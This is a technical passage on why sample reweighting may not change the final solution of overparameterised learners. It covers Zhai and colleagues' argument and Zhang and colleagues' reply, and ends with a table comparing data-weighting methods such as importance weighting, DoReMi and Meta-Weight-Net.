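In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) object to sample weights of any kind. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training with equal weights. The objection applies to overparameterised learners, which have more parameters than training samples and can bring the loss on every sample to zero.

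The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared error. Each sample's gradient is a multiple of its input, so training can only move the parameters by a combination of the inputs, whatever the weights are. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the samples perfectly. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore reaches the same parameters as ordinary training, although the weights can change the path and speed of training.

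For example, suppose two samples have perpendicular inputs of length 1, so that each error shrinks independently. With a step size of 0.1, a weight of 0.5 multiplies a sample's error by 0.95 at every update, and a weight of 0.01 multiplies it by 0.999. After 100 updates, 0.6 percent of the first error and 90 percent of the second remain. After 10,000 updates, both are close to zero. If the second label is wrong, its low weight only delays the harm from fitting it.

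Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide networks, where the difference between weighted and ordinary training shrinks as the width grows. For classification with a linear model, they show that the sample weights don't affect the final boundary between the classes. A penalty on large parameters helps only if it is strong enough to keep the model from fitting the training data. They checked the basic result with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits. Ordinary training, importance weighting and a method that keeps raising the weight of the group with the highest loss all ended with the same parameters. This was still true with a weak penalty, but with a strong one each method reached a different solution.

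The proofs assume that every weight settles at a value above zero. Zhang and colleagues reply that this assumption doesn't hold for weights learned from trusted data, because in their analysis the weights of mislabelled samples reach exactly zero. In the illustration, the learner no longer has to fit a sample with zero weight, so that sample's error remains. The solution that training reaches then depends on which samples still have nonzero weight.

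The reply is correct, but it applies only to methods that set weights to exactly zero and keep them there. A sigmoid or a softmax never outputs exactly zero, and if its small weights level off above zero, the assumption holds again. Zhang and colleagues' theorem no longer guarantees zeros once the loss on the trusted data is low. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, Meta-Weight-Net, which uses a sigmoid, ended up performing worse than ordinary training, as one would expect if low weights only delay memorisation. Discarding the lowest-weighted samples or stopping early avoids the problem more reliably.

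The objection is also weaker when the learner can't fit all its data. A language model that reads trillions of tokens about once never gets close to zero loss, so sample weights can affect the final model. The risk that they won't is greatest with small datasets and many passes, as in image classification and some fine-tuning. For such cases, Zhai and colleagues recommend more training samples or a better starting point, since both change the final model. Good generated data can provide those extra samples, so it can help even when weights have no effect.

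The table compares the methods in their usual forms.

| Method | Signal | Granularity | Needs real target data | Adapts during training | Can score new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Density ratio | Sample or group | Yes | No | Yes, with a trained classifier |
| Influence functions, TracIn, LESS | Estimated effect on a target loss | Sample | Yes | Usually not | Yes, with a new gradient for each |
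| Loss-based and curriculum rules | Difficulty | Sample | No | Yes | Yes |
| DoReMi | Loss of a proxy model | Source | No | No | Only from known sources |
| ODM | Current loss | Source | No | Yes | Only from known sources |
| Judges and filters | Apparent quality | Sample | No | No | Yes |
| SunGen | Error-tolerant loss on synthetic data | Sample | No | Yes | No |
| Meta-gradient, separate weights | Post-update real loss | Sample | Yes | Yes | Only with a new meta-gradient |
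| Meta-gradient, weight network | Post-update real loss | Sample | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MetaOPD | Post-update loss on reference solutions | Token | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generator training by meta-gradient | Effect on any differentiable property | Sample | Depends on the property | Yes | Only with a new meta-gradient |
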